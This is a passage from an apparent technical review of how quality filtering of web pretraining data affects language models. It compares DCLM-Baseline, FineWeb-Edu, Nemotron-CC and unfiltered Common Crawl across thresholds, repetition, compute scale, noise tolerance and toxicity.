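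This result need not contradict the results on C4. A classifier trained to find lessons and explanations is less likely to favour novels than one whose reference texts include books, so the direction of the effect could depend on the quality filter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu from Apertus's toxicity filter, citing the educational prompt behind both datasets, but a training experiment is still needed to confirm that choice.

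## Keeping only the best documents

Even the strictest quality filter that Longpre and colleagues tried kept 46% of C4. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two corpora from 2024, each contain about a tenth of a pool that cruder filters had already cleaned. Both improved results on standard tests, and the size of the improvement depends on the reference documents and the kind of question.

### DCLM-Baseline

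DCLM-Baseline began as 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Its developers applied the heuristic rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, and removed near-duplicates. They then trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents with fastText, a simple and very fast program that scores a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Half of the training documents were synthetic instructions and popular Reddit answers, used as examples of good text, and half were random web pages from the pool. The developers kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens.

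To choose this recipe, the developers trained models of 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from each of several versions. The table gives their scores on CORE and MMLU. CORE is an average over 22 tests on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. On MMLU, guessing scores 25.

| Reference documents | Share kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit answers | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
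| Instructions and Reddit answers | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instructions and Reddit answers | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-3's references | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (an imitation of WebText) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Keeping 10% instead of 20% raised CORE by 2.3 points. The choice of references mattered more, with the best set beating the others by 3.5 to 6.3 points at the same threshold. The MMLU scores are too close to guessing to add much. A model trained on the original RefinedWeb, without any quality classifier, scored 36.9 on CORE. That comparison is rough because RefinedWeb's text was extracted with different software, but it suggests that keeping the tenth of documents that most resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 may be no better than using no classifier. *DataComp-LM* also acknowledges that its experiments did not sufficiently explore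 variation between runs.

With twice as much training, a model trained on the finished corpus reached 50.8 on MMLU. *Gaperon* found that this classifier ranks MMLU samples very highly, so the corpus might include test questions. To check, the developers deleted passages that matched MMLU questions and their answer options, then trained again. In that comparison, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. Copied questions therefore don't explain the gain, although text that merely resembles exam questions still might.

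### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's ratings to define a good document. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt instructed the model to add up points for separate criteria. It also focused the ratings on primary and middle school knowledge, because the model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

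The researchers trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings. It represents a page's content as a list of numbers and computes a score as a weighted sum of them. Running it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. The researchers rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages with at least a 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. On pages held out from training, the small model's decisions had an F1 score of 82%, measured against Llama's ratings rather than human judgment.

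To test the filter, the researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Accuracy on MMLU was 37% with FineWeb-Edu and 33% with FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 57% with FineWeb-Edu and 46% with FineWeb. The filter did not improve results on every test. The researchers chose a threshold of 3 as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene.

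In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) directly compare a looser and a stricter threshold on this score. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, 73% of which came from the corpus under test.

| Test | Threshold 2 (5.4 trillion tokens) | Threshold 3 (1.3 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder questions | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.9 |
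| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 53.2 | 53.2 |

The stricter threshold improved some abilities at the expense of others and left the average unchanged. Repetition may account for part of the losses. The researchers estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only 200 billion distinct tokens after all near-duplicates are removed, compared with 1.1 trillion in the looser version. Training on 730 billion tokens therefore covered FineWeb-Edu's distinct tokens more than three times on average.

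Developers have since refined both methods. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a fastText filter whose developers revised its reference documents over several rounds, assuming that text that improves a language model also makes a good reference. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) filters a version of FineWeb-Edu again, keeping only documents that score above the median on each of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. If the three scores were unrelated, an eighth of the documents would pass. But developers still use the 2024 corpora. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, lists FineWeb-Edu among its training data.

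### Goodhart's law

The results for DCLM-Baseline might suggest that a stricter threshold is always better. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this by tightening a filter like GPT-3's in six steps. The classifier distinguished OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Instead of using a fixed cutoff, the filter draws a random number from a Pareto distribution for each document and keeps the document if that number exceeds 1 − s, where s is its score. With the form of the distribution that starts at zero, this gives

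P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

A document with a score of 1 always stays. One with a score of 0 stays half the time when α is 1, but only 0.4% of the time when α is 8. Raising α from 1 to 8 increased the share of documents discarded from 41% to 93%.

Gao collected 40 gigabytes of text at every filter setting, using more of the crawl when the filter was stricter. He then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and gave it 13 tests. Average accuracy first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On nearly all of the tests, the model trained on the most heavily filtered text was not the best. The best setting differed between tests, and several tests showed no clear trend. The published error bars don't cover differences between training runs.

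His explanation is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The classifier's score tracks quality in an ordinary sample of web pages because good pages tend to resemble the references. A strict filter selects the pages that resemble the references most, and those pages may share only the references' surface features.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 pages, of which 190 are good. Ten worthless pages imitate the references so well that they get the highest scores. The good pages rank next, followed by 800 poor ones. If we keep the top half, 38% of the remaining pages are good. Keeping the top fifth raises this to 95%, but keeping the top 2% lowers it to 50%, because ten of the 20 remaining pages are imitations.

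Gao refers specifically to regressional Goodharting, in which a score is the sum of quality and random error, so the highest scores tend to include large positive errors. That alone may not explain his result, because a stricter threshold never lowers average quality if score and quality are jointly normal. For performance to fall, something else must go wrong, such as the imitations in the example or the loss of whole kinds of useful text.

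To test whether the filter was removing useful text, Gao trained another classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText and applied it to each filtered set. The share of book-like documents stayed roughly level until the filter had discarded about 60% of the crawl, then dropped sharply. It should have risen as the filter got stricter if the filter favoured good writing in general. Text resembling abstracts of medical papers began to disappear earlier. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which uses narrative passages, fell later than the share of book-like documents, after the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of the crawl. This order fits his explanation, but he didn't restore the missing text to see whether the scores recovered.

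These findings are compatible with those for DCLM-Baseline. The DCLM developers compared four reference collections, and OpenWebText2, the one Gao used, gave the lowest CORE score. A stricter threshold should work better with a classifier whose scores track usefulness more closely, and Gao did not expect his thresholds to apply to other classifiers.

### Better test results without better prediction of the references

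Nait Saada and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025 as *The data-quality illusion*, found that training on the pages these classifiers select often doesn't make a model better at predicting the reference documents. This conflicts with the usual justification for the classifiers, which is that developers want to train on the reference documents but don't have enough of them, so they look for similar pages.

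The researchers filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, with classifiers based on five reference collections. These included OpenOrca, a set of answers by OpenAI's models, and KnowledgePile, a set of scientific blogs and papers. For each collection they varied the share of documents kept and trained models of 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science test. As selection became stricter, loss on the reference collections first fell and then rose, except on ARC-Easy, which they also used as a reference set. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as references, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the references worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus did.

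The explanation lies in what the classifier compares. If p_ref(x) is the probability of a document among the references and p_web(x) its probability in the web corpus, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives it the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

This score ranks documents in the same order as the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x). A document can therefore score high either because it is common among the references or because it is rare on the web.

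For example, suppose practical guides make up 40% of the references and 20% of the web, while worked solutions to exercises make up 10% of the references and 1% of the web. The ratio is 2 for guides and 10 for solutions, so the classifier scores solutions higher even though guides are four times as common among the references. A filter that keeps the top 1% of the web would keep only solutions. A model trained on them would predict guides poorly, and its average loss on the references could easily rise.

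To check this account, the researchers sorted the KnowledgePile documents into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the trained models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring group but got much worse at predicting the lowest, so the classifier in effect filters the reference documents too. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile also improved its accuracy on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole collection did not.

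They also compared the classifier with importance sampling, a method meant to reproduce the mix of documents in the references. With OpenOrca as the reference collection, importance sampling gave lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier but worse test accuracy. When the references were the test questions, it gave both lower loss and better accuracy, so closeness to the references helps only if the references are close to the test.

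Another experiment suggests that filtered data can be better than an unlimited supply of reference text. The researchers took the 20% of the web corpus that most resembled OpenOrca and used it as the reference collection for a new classifier. A model trained directly on this collection reached 50.1% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for one trained on the 1% that the new classifier rated highest. But keeping 1% instead of 20% is also much more selective, so the result doesn't prove that the extra round of classification caused the improvement.

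Document length is an example of the surface features that worried Gao. Texts in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filters help mainly by removing bad data, not by extracting a tiny "golden" subset. They argue that selection works because the retained pages are far from typical web text, and that these pages need not be close to the references. In their experiments, test accuracy usually kept improving as the filter became stricter, well beyond the removal of a worst few percent, so their conclusion does not support light filtering. Most of the evidence comes from small models and one science test.

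### Less varied text and missing subjects

Keeping only the documents that score highest on one measure narrows the range of scores. How much other variety this removes depends on what the score is related to. When Penedo and colleagues sorted samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by topic, they found that their filter strongly favoured education, history and politics, and reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

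They also measured how well models trained on each corpus predicted different kinds of text. The FineWeb model was better on general web pages, Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American English. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. Strict selection therefore doesn't always make a model worse at specialised subjects. An educational filter can improve coverage of science, whereas Gao's filter, based on pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed text that resembled medical abstracts. The FineWeb-Edu model's weaker fit to 4chan and African American English is probably a disadvantage for anyone who wants a model to recognise abuse or serve speakers of that dialect, but nobody has published a toxicity detection test like the one Longpre and colleagues ran for either corpus.

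Nait Saada and colleagues found some evidence that models learn less from the very best documents than from a broader selection. Models trained on pages with average OpenOrca scores predicted text from the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did. The researchers suggest that the average pages may be more diverse. Models trained on the average pages also predicted text from the bottom 30% better than models trained on that text did.

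Standard tests don't always detect such a loss, because a model can lose a great deal of knowledge about films or travel without scoring lower on a science exam. When the DCLM developers replaced a third of the C4 training set with Wikipedia, books, research papers and code, a small model's CORE score, which covers 22 tests, rose from 23.7 to 25.9. The same change to DCLM-Baseline lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. On these tests, at least, the web pages selected for DCLM-Baseline were already better than the collections that developers usually add for quality.

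### Repeating good text or adding worse text

A small corpus can also be too small for a long training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, while Su and colleagues estimate that DCLM-Baseline contains about 1 trillion distinct tokens. Training for 15 trillion tokens would repeat each distinct text about 15 times with DCLM-Baseline alone, and about 75 times with FineWeb-Edu alone. To train for that long, developers can repeat the good documents or add worse ones.

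*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using the same total amount of training. One model trained for ten epochs on text from DCLM-Baseline, and another trained for a single epoch on ten times as much text from the pool it came from, a reproduction of RefinedWeb. The repeated text gave better results at several model sizes, provided that the researchers adjusted weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step and makes it harder to memorise individual documents. RefinedWeb has already passed heuristic filters, so the experiment doesn't test repeated text against an unfiltered pool. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* examines that comparison at high compute.

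The table gives CORE scores for models of 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. More epochs mean fewer distinct tokens.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Fresh text still gave the best results, but doubling the weight decay narrowed its lead over ten epochs of repeated text from 6.1 points to 2.7. Five epochs lowered results only slightly. Repetition hurt better corpora no less than worse ones, so DCLM-Baseline does best because it starts from a higher level.

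Repeating a smaller corpus works less well than training once on a larger one when the smaller corpus has too little distinct text for the size of the model. In experiments with a fixed amount of training, repeating a very small sample of DCLM-Baseline gave worse results than one epoch on RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues also expect that a developer with far more compute than data would get better results from repeating the larger corpus a couple of times than from repeating the smaller one many times.

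Developers can repeat the best documents more often than the others they keep. Fang and colleagues assigned each document a number of copies that rose with its quality score, up to five for the best. On a sample of DCLM-Baseline small enough to make repetition necessary, the resulting model scored 41.2 on CORE, compared with 40.4 for a model trained on a wider selection with about three copies of each document. When distinct text was plentiful, one copy of each of the best documents worked as well as graded copies on CORE and slightly better on MMLU. The differences are small, but they suggest that a hard cutoff wastes information when data is scarce, because it treats a document just above the threshold like the best one in the corpus.

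### Recovering discarded text

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to ease the choice between repeating text and using worse text by finding good documents that other filters had thrown away. They estimate that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers each find only around 10% of the high-quality text. To build their own corpus, Nemotron-CC, they combined the DCLM classifier with two others that predict the educational ratings given by two different language models. Each classifier sorts the documents into 20 equal groups, and a document keeps the highest of its three ranks.

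If all three classifiers ranked the same documents highest, the top group would contain 5% of documents. If their rankings were unrelated, it would contain 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. It actually held 12.6% of the tokens. Shares of tokens and documents can differ, but this suggests that the classifiers' top choices overlap little, and that a developer who relies on one classifier discards much of what another would have ranked highest.

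To find out which groups were useful, the researchers continued training a partly trained model with some text from each group and compared the test results. They then merged the 20 groups into five quality levels. They also stopped applying heuristic rules to documents the classifiers rated highly, because those rules had removed 18% of the high-quality tokens.

A language model rewrote the documents in the lowest level, about 400 billion tokens, in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter while keeping the information. The same model turned the best documents into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts, so that training could use new wording instead of repeating the same text. The finished corpus has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text.

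| Corpus | Distinct original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full corpus has more than four times as much distinct text as DCLM-Baseline and matched its results, so much of what the DCLM filter discards can be useful, at least after rewriting. The best part of Nemotron-CC did better than both, which is again evidence for strict selection when a trillion tokens of training is enough. But nearly half of that part is generated question-and-answer pairs, which resemble the tests in form, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of better selection.

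Su and colleagues also trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Llama 3.1 of the same size. Their model averaged 64.7 on ten tests, and Llama 3.1 averaged 64.2. Their model scored 5 points higher on MMLU but slightly lower on six of the ten tests. The two models differ in much more than how their developers filtered web text.

### Diversity of a model's output

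Heavy filtering clearly reduces some kinds of variety in the subjects and styles a corpus covers. It could also affect how much a model's responses vary when it is given the same prompt several times, but the results above are all test scores and losses, which don't measure this. A multiple-choice test, for example, has one correct answer per question, so its score doesn't show whether a model can tell a story in several good ways.

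As with toxicity, the effect on output probably depends on the prompt. Suppose folk tales and personal anecdotes are equally common in a corpus and equally likely to begin with a certain sentence. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly will continue that sentence as a folk tale half the time. If a filter keeps all the folk tales but only a tenth of the anecdotes, the share of folk tales rises to 91%, and the continuations become much more alike. If the prompt clearly asks for an anecdote, the filter changes little, as long as enough anecdotes remain for the model to learn their full range.

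A direct test would be to train models on the same number of tokens at several thresholds, sample many continuations of each prompt from each model, and compare how much the continuations differ in wording and content. The prompts would need to include both open-ended and specific ones. The more varied continuations would also need to be checked for coherence, because a model trained on scrambled pages would also produce varied text.

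## How the value of filtering changes with model size and compute

Whether it is better to repeat good text or add worse text depends on the length of the training run. A short run uses only part of a web crawl, so the filter only determines which part, and discarding poor pages has no downside. In a run long enough to repeat a small filtered corpus, the choice is between adding the discarded pages and training on the good pages again.

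### How quickly repeated text loses its value

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeating training data hurts performance. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens of C4 had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens. Repeating the data beyond about 16 epochs helped very little.

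They summarise this with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. For small R, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. D′ can't exceed about 16 times U, however long the training lasts.

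The table applies the formula to a hypothetical pool of 100 billion tokens and a filter that keeps 10 billion of them. All figures except the ratio are in billions of tokens.

| Length of training | Effective data, filtered | Effective data, whole pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 78 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 149 | 372 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 777 | 4.9 |

If a token that passes the filter is worth twice as much as an average token from the pool, filtering is better at 100 billion training tokens and worse at 400 billion. This is a simplification, because good and poor text may lose value at different rates.

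Languages with less text online reach this tradeoff early. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), for example, tests German models trained on 100 billion tokens, enough for about 3.6 epochs on a dense core of 28 billion. The largest English models reach it too. A model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Repeating the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline to that length gives about 18 trillion effective tokens by the formula, or about 12 trillion if only 1 trillion of the original tokens are distinct, as Su and colleagues estimate.

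### The same tradeoff in vision-language models

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that a filter lost its advantage as training continued. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. One filter, modelled on the one behind the public LAION dataset, kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted their images according to an existing model.

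After 128 million training examples, the filtered data gave 7.5% higher accuracy on average over 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, training had repeated each filtered pair about 35 times, but each pair in the unfiltered pool only three or four times. Longer training also favored looser thresholds. With 32 million examples, keeping the top 10 to 20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, while with 640 million the order was reversed. Goyal and colleagues conclude that choosing a good threshold requires knowing how much compute the training run will use.

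The crossing point doesn't apply to text, because CLIP training often runs for 30 to 40 epochs, far more than language model training usually does. CLIP also learns by comparing image-text pairs with one another, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues therefore expect that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool, even for CLIP.

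### A looser threshold for larger models, without repetition

Repetition is not the only reason for the best threshold to change. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a filter that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers used it to keep 3%, 10%, 30% or all of Nemotron-CC, and trained language models of many sizes for at most one epoch. Judged by average accuracy on ten benchmarks, the best choice was 3% for training runs below 10²¹ FLOP, 10% around 10²² and 30% beyond 10²³. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A run takes about six of them per parameter for each token.) The researchers fitted a curve to the best share:

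best share to keep ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25 percent

where C is the compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share by about 1.8. Taken literally, the curve reaches 100% near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the researchers warn that a different curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. Keeping all of Nemotron-CC also isn't the same as using no filter, since Su and colleagues had already cleaned that corpus and rewritten part of it.

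In these results, model size and training length grow together. When the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best threshold loosened much more slowly. This suggests that large models benefit more than small ones from text of mixed quality, whether or not the good text has run out.

### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* takes this trend to its limit. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto compare datasets by the best result each can give at any cost:

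L*(D) = min over M and N of the loss after training on D

where M is the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. A small, clean dataset has no advantage under this definition from being quick to train on.

Since nobody can train for many epochs on all of Common Crawl, researchers drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens. They filtered each sample as a developer would filter the whole, which kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered data the same. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and they tuned weight decay for every run to reduce the damage from repetition. They tested five filters on the smallest sample.

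| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the filters above and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
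| DCLM-Baseline | The best of RefinedWeb by quality score, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models did so earlier. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing so against the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

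This result is more convincing because the researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts, all of which are much cleaner than a raw crawl and should favour a model trained on filtered data. Training on the unfiltered sample even gave better results on English text than training on the English-only sample, although more than 70% of the unfiltered sample had failed the English filter. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

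The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is less fair, because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters. The researchers therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Fang and colleagues found that ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of a larger, less strictly filtered corpus. The two findings are compatible because Fang and colleagues gave both models the same compute, whereas Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto kept training until the filtered data stopped improving the model.

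They then varied the sample size, using only RefinedWeb for comparison. The table shows when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text first beat the best result the same model could reach on RefinedWeb with any amount of training. The last two columns are calculated from the number of epochs.

| Sample | Epochs needed | Tokens of training | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
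| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Overtaking RefinedWeb took about 150 times as much compute on a sample 15 times as large. Larger models needed fewer epochs to do it. The 80-million-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample, but the researchers predict that it never would on the largest. Training it longer doesn't help, because loss can start to rise again after about 100 epochs. A larger pool therefore needs a larger model.

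### Junk text and spare capacity

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, the researchers added junk to the smallest sample. Some of it was random strings of 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long. The rest was the scrambled web pages described earlier, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

Random strings and scrambled pages both hurt the smallest model at every dose. The harm shrank as models grew, and the 330-million-parameter model began to benefit from scrambled pages after about 11 billion tokens of training, at every dose except the largest. Random strings harmed small models less than scrambled pages did, perhaps because random strings are easier to tell apart from real text. They also contain less to learn, so large models gained little from them.

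Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found a similar tolerance in a model with only 124 million parameters. They mixed random tokens into OpenWebText and measured loss on clean text. Loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. They argue this is because noise and real text almost never share the same opening words, so what a model learns about one hardly affects its predictions for the other.

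Ru and colleagues caution that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better results on other tasks, but their evidence that noise harms those results is weak. Simple classifiers built on the models' internal representations averaged 71.2% accuracy without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. Accuracy fell to 69.8% only with a different kind of noise, concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, and the drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

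Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto suggest that a large model can handle bad text in components that don't interfere with the ones it uses for good text, while a small model has none to spare. They demonstrate this with a much simpler model that predicts outputs from inputs through a matrix of rank r, which means that it can represent at most r independent patterns. The data come from several tasks, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so a model can always tell which task it faces. If σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … are the strengths of the patterns in the data, the smallest error the model can reach is

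σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

A model of rank r fits only the r strongest patterns in its data. A pattern is stronger when its task makes up more of the data, so junk can keep a low-rank model from learning useful patterns. Suppose 60% of a corpus is scrambled pages, 30% is ordinary prose and 10% is medical articles, and each part contains one equally clear pattern, unrelated to the others. A model of rank 2 fits the scrambled pages and the prose, but learns nothing from the medical articles. If a filter removes the scrambled pages, the same model fits both useful patterns. A model of rank 3 fits all three patterns without the filter, so it gains nothing from filtering.

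This example reproduces the main finding, that filtering helps small models and makes no difference to large ones. It doesn't explain why large models did better with scrambled pages than without them, because its junk has nothing in common with the useful text. It also assumes unlimited data, whereas in a real training run of fixed length, every scrambled page replaces a good one. Nait Saada and colleagues studied that case with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found that the advantage of training on less scrambled data largely persisted as models grew. Junk seems to do little harm when a developer adds it to good text and has enough compute for the extra training, but more harm when it displaces good text.

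### False statements that look like good text

The exception that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* makes for contradictory text applies to large models too, because nothing marks a false statement in an otherwise normal article as bad. The appendix works out when a filter would help. Suppose that a model answers a question by weighing up the training passages most similar to it, and that a share q of them give the right answer. The filter then lowers the model's loss on that question by

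−ln( q + (1 − q) × (share of wrong passages kept / share of right passages kept) )

A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong passages than of the right ones. How much it can help depends on q. In the small search for medical genetics described earlier, about 92% of the documents that took a side were right. A perfect filter would reduce the loss by only 0.08 there, compared with 0.69 if right and wrong passages were equally common.

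A strict filter can easily raise the loss. For example, keeping 1% of the right passages and 2% of the wrong ones raises it by about 0.08. A filter that selects for style could do this, since a confidently stated falsehood may be better written than a correct answer on a forum.

### The estimate for all of Common Crawl

The researchers used the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool to beat training on RefinedWeb. They estimated about 10³⁰ FLOP, whether they fixed training at 600 tokens per parameter or at four epochs. They put the largest training runs so far at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

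The agreement between the two estimates provides limited reassurance. At six operations per parameter and token, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for more than 40 epochs on the pool at 600 tokens per parameter, or a model with about 170 trillion parameters for four epochs. Both estimates also rest on the same small experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the largest sample, so the extrapolation covers more than nine orders of magnitude in compute and a factor of 24,000 in the amount of text. Some of the crossing points are also extrapolated, from runs that stopped too early.

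Duplicates are also a problem, because a random sample contains far fewer of them than the full crawl. A page with 1,000 copies in the pool will probably not appear in the smallest sample, which is about 3 millionths of the pool, but a model trained on the whole pool processes all 1,000 copies in every epoch. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which tested models of 34 to 344 million parameters, treats repeated text within a corpus as a source of wasted compute. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto acknowledge that the samples and the full crawl differ in this way, but don't expect it to change their general conclusion. At the very least, their results give no reason to keep duplicates.

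The estimate supports moderate filtering for developers today. The RefinedWeb version of the pool has about 24 trillion tokens, and large models are commonly trained on about 15 trillion, so a developer can apply those rules without the repetition that DCLM-Baseline would require. Using no filter becomes attractive only at a scale that nobody has reached, so the practical choice is between loose and strict filters.

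### Tests since May 2026

No one seems to have published an attempt to replicate or refute these results. In the closest later experiment, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the same unfiltered pool with DCLM-Baseline, training models with 80 million active parameters on 1.6 billion tokens. One epoch of unfiltered text gave better results than 32 epochs of DCLM-Baseline, which is roughly how much repetition such a strict filter would require. When both had the same number of epochs, the filtered text gave better results. Jha and colleagues expect a filter of intermediate strictness to outperform both extremes, which fits the other results at limited compute.

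Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model has many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested only ordinary dense models, and they warn that mixture-of-experts models might need more careful filtering.

Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive to repetition. It began to hurt their performance at four epochs, compared with about eight for dense models, and at 32 epochs they lost their usual advantage over dense models and did worse. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, restored that advantage even beyond 64 epochs. The sensitivity to repetition counts against small, strictly filtered corpora. But training on the whole pool long enough to beat a filtered version also takes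 repetition, about ten epochs in the largest dense experiment, so it isn't clear whether the finding favors filtering or using the whole pool.

### Light filters and toxic output

These results are weak evidence about removing only the worst documents, because even the mildest of the five filters discards half of the pool. Dropping the most toxic 5%, as Apertus does, leaves 95% of the distinct text, so a developer runs out of data only slightly sooner. The argument against filtering at high compute therefore applies mainly to filters that keep only the best documents. It could still apply to a light filter if the discarded 5% contained something that the rest of the corpus lacks, such as examples of abuse, but the experiments didn't test that.

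These studies also measured only loss and benchmark accuracy. A lower loss means that a model imitates text more accurately, including abusive text when the prompt calls for it. Spare capacity may help a model keep abuse out of its continuations of ordinary prompts, because the model can represent abusive and ordinary text separately. For the same reason, a large model trained on the whole crawl should continue an abusive prompt more faithfully. The studies also tested only base models, and Li and colleagues argue that toxic pretraining data can make it easier to steer a model away from toxic output later.

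## What remains of the effect after post-training

Most people use language models only after post-training, which directly targets the behaviour that the toxicity experiments measured. If a developer can teach any base model to be polite, a filter that halves toxic generation before post-training may make no difference afterwards. The filter might even do harm, because it weakens the model's ability to detect toxicity, and a model that recognises abuse poorly may be harder to train not to produce it.

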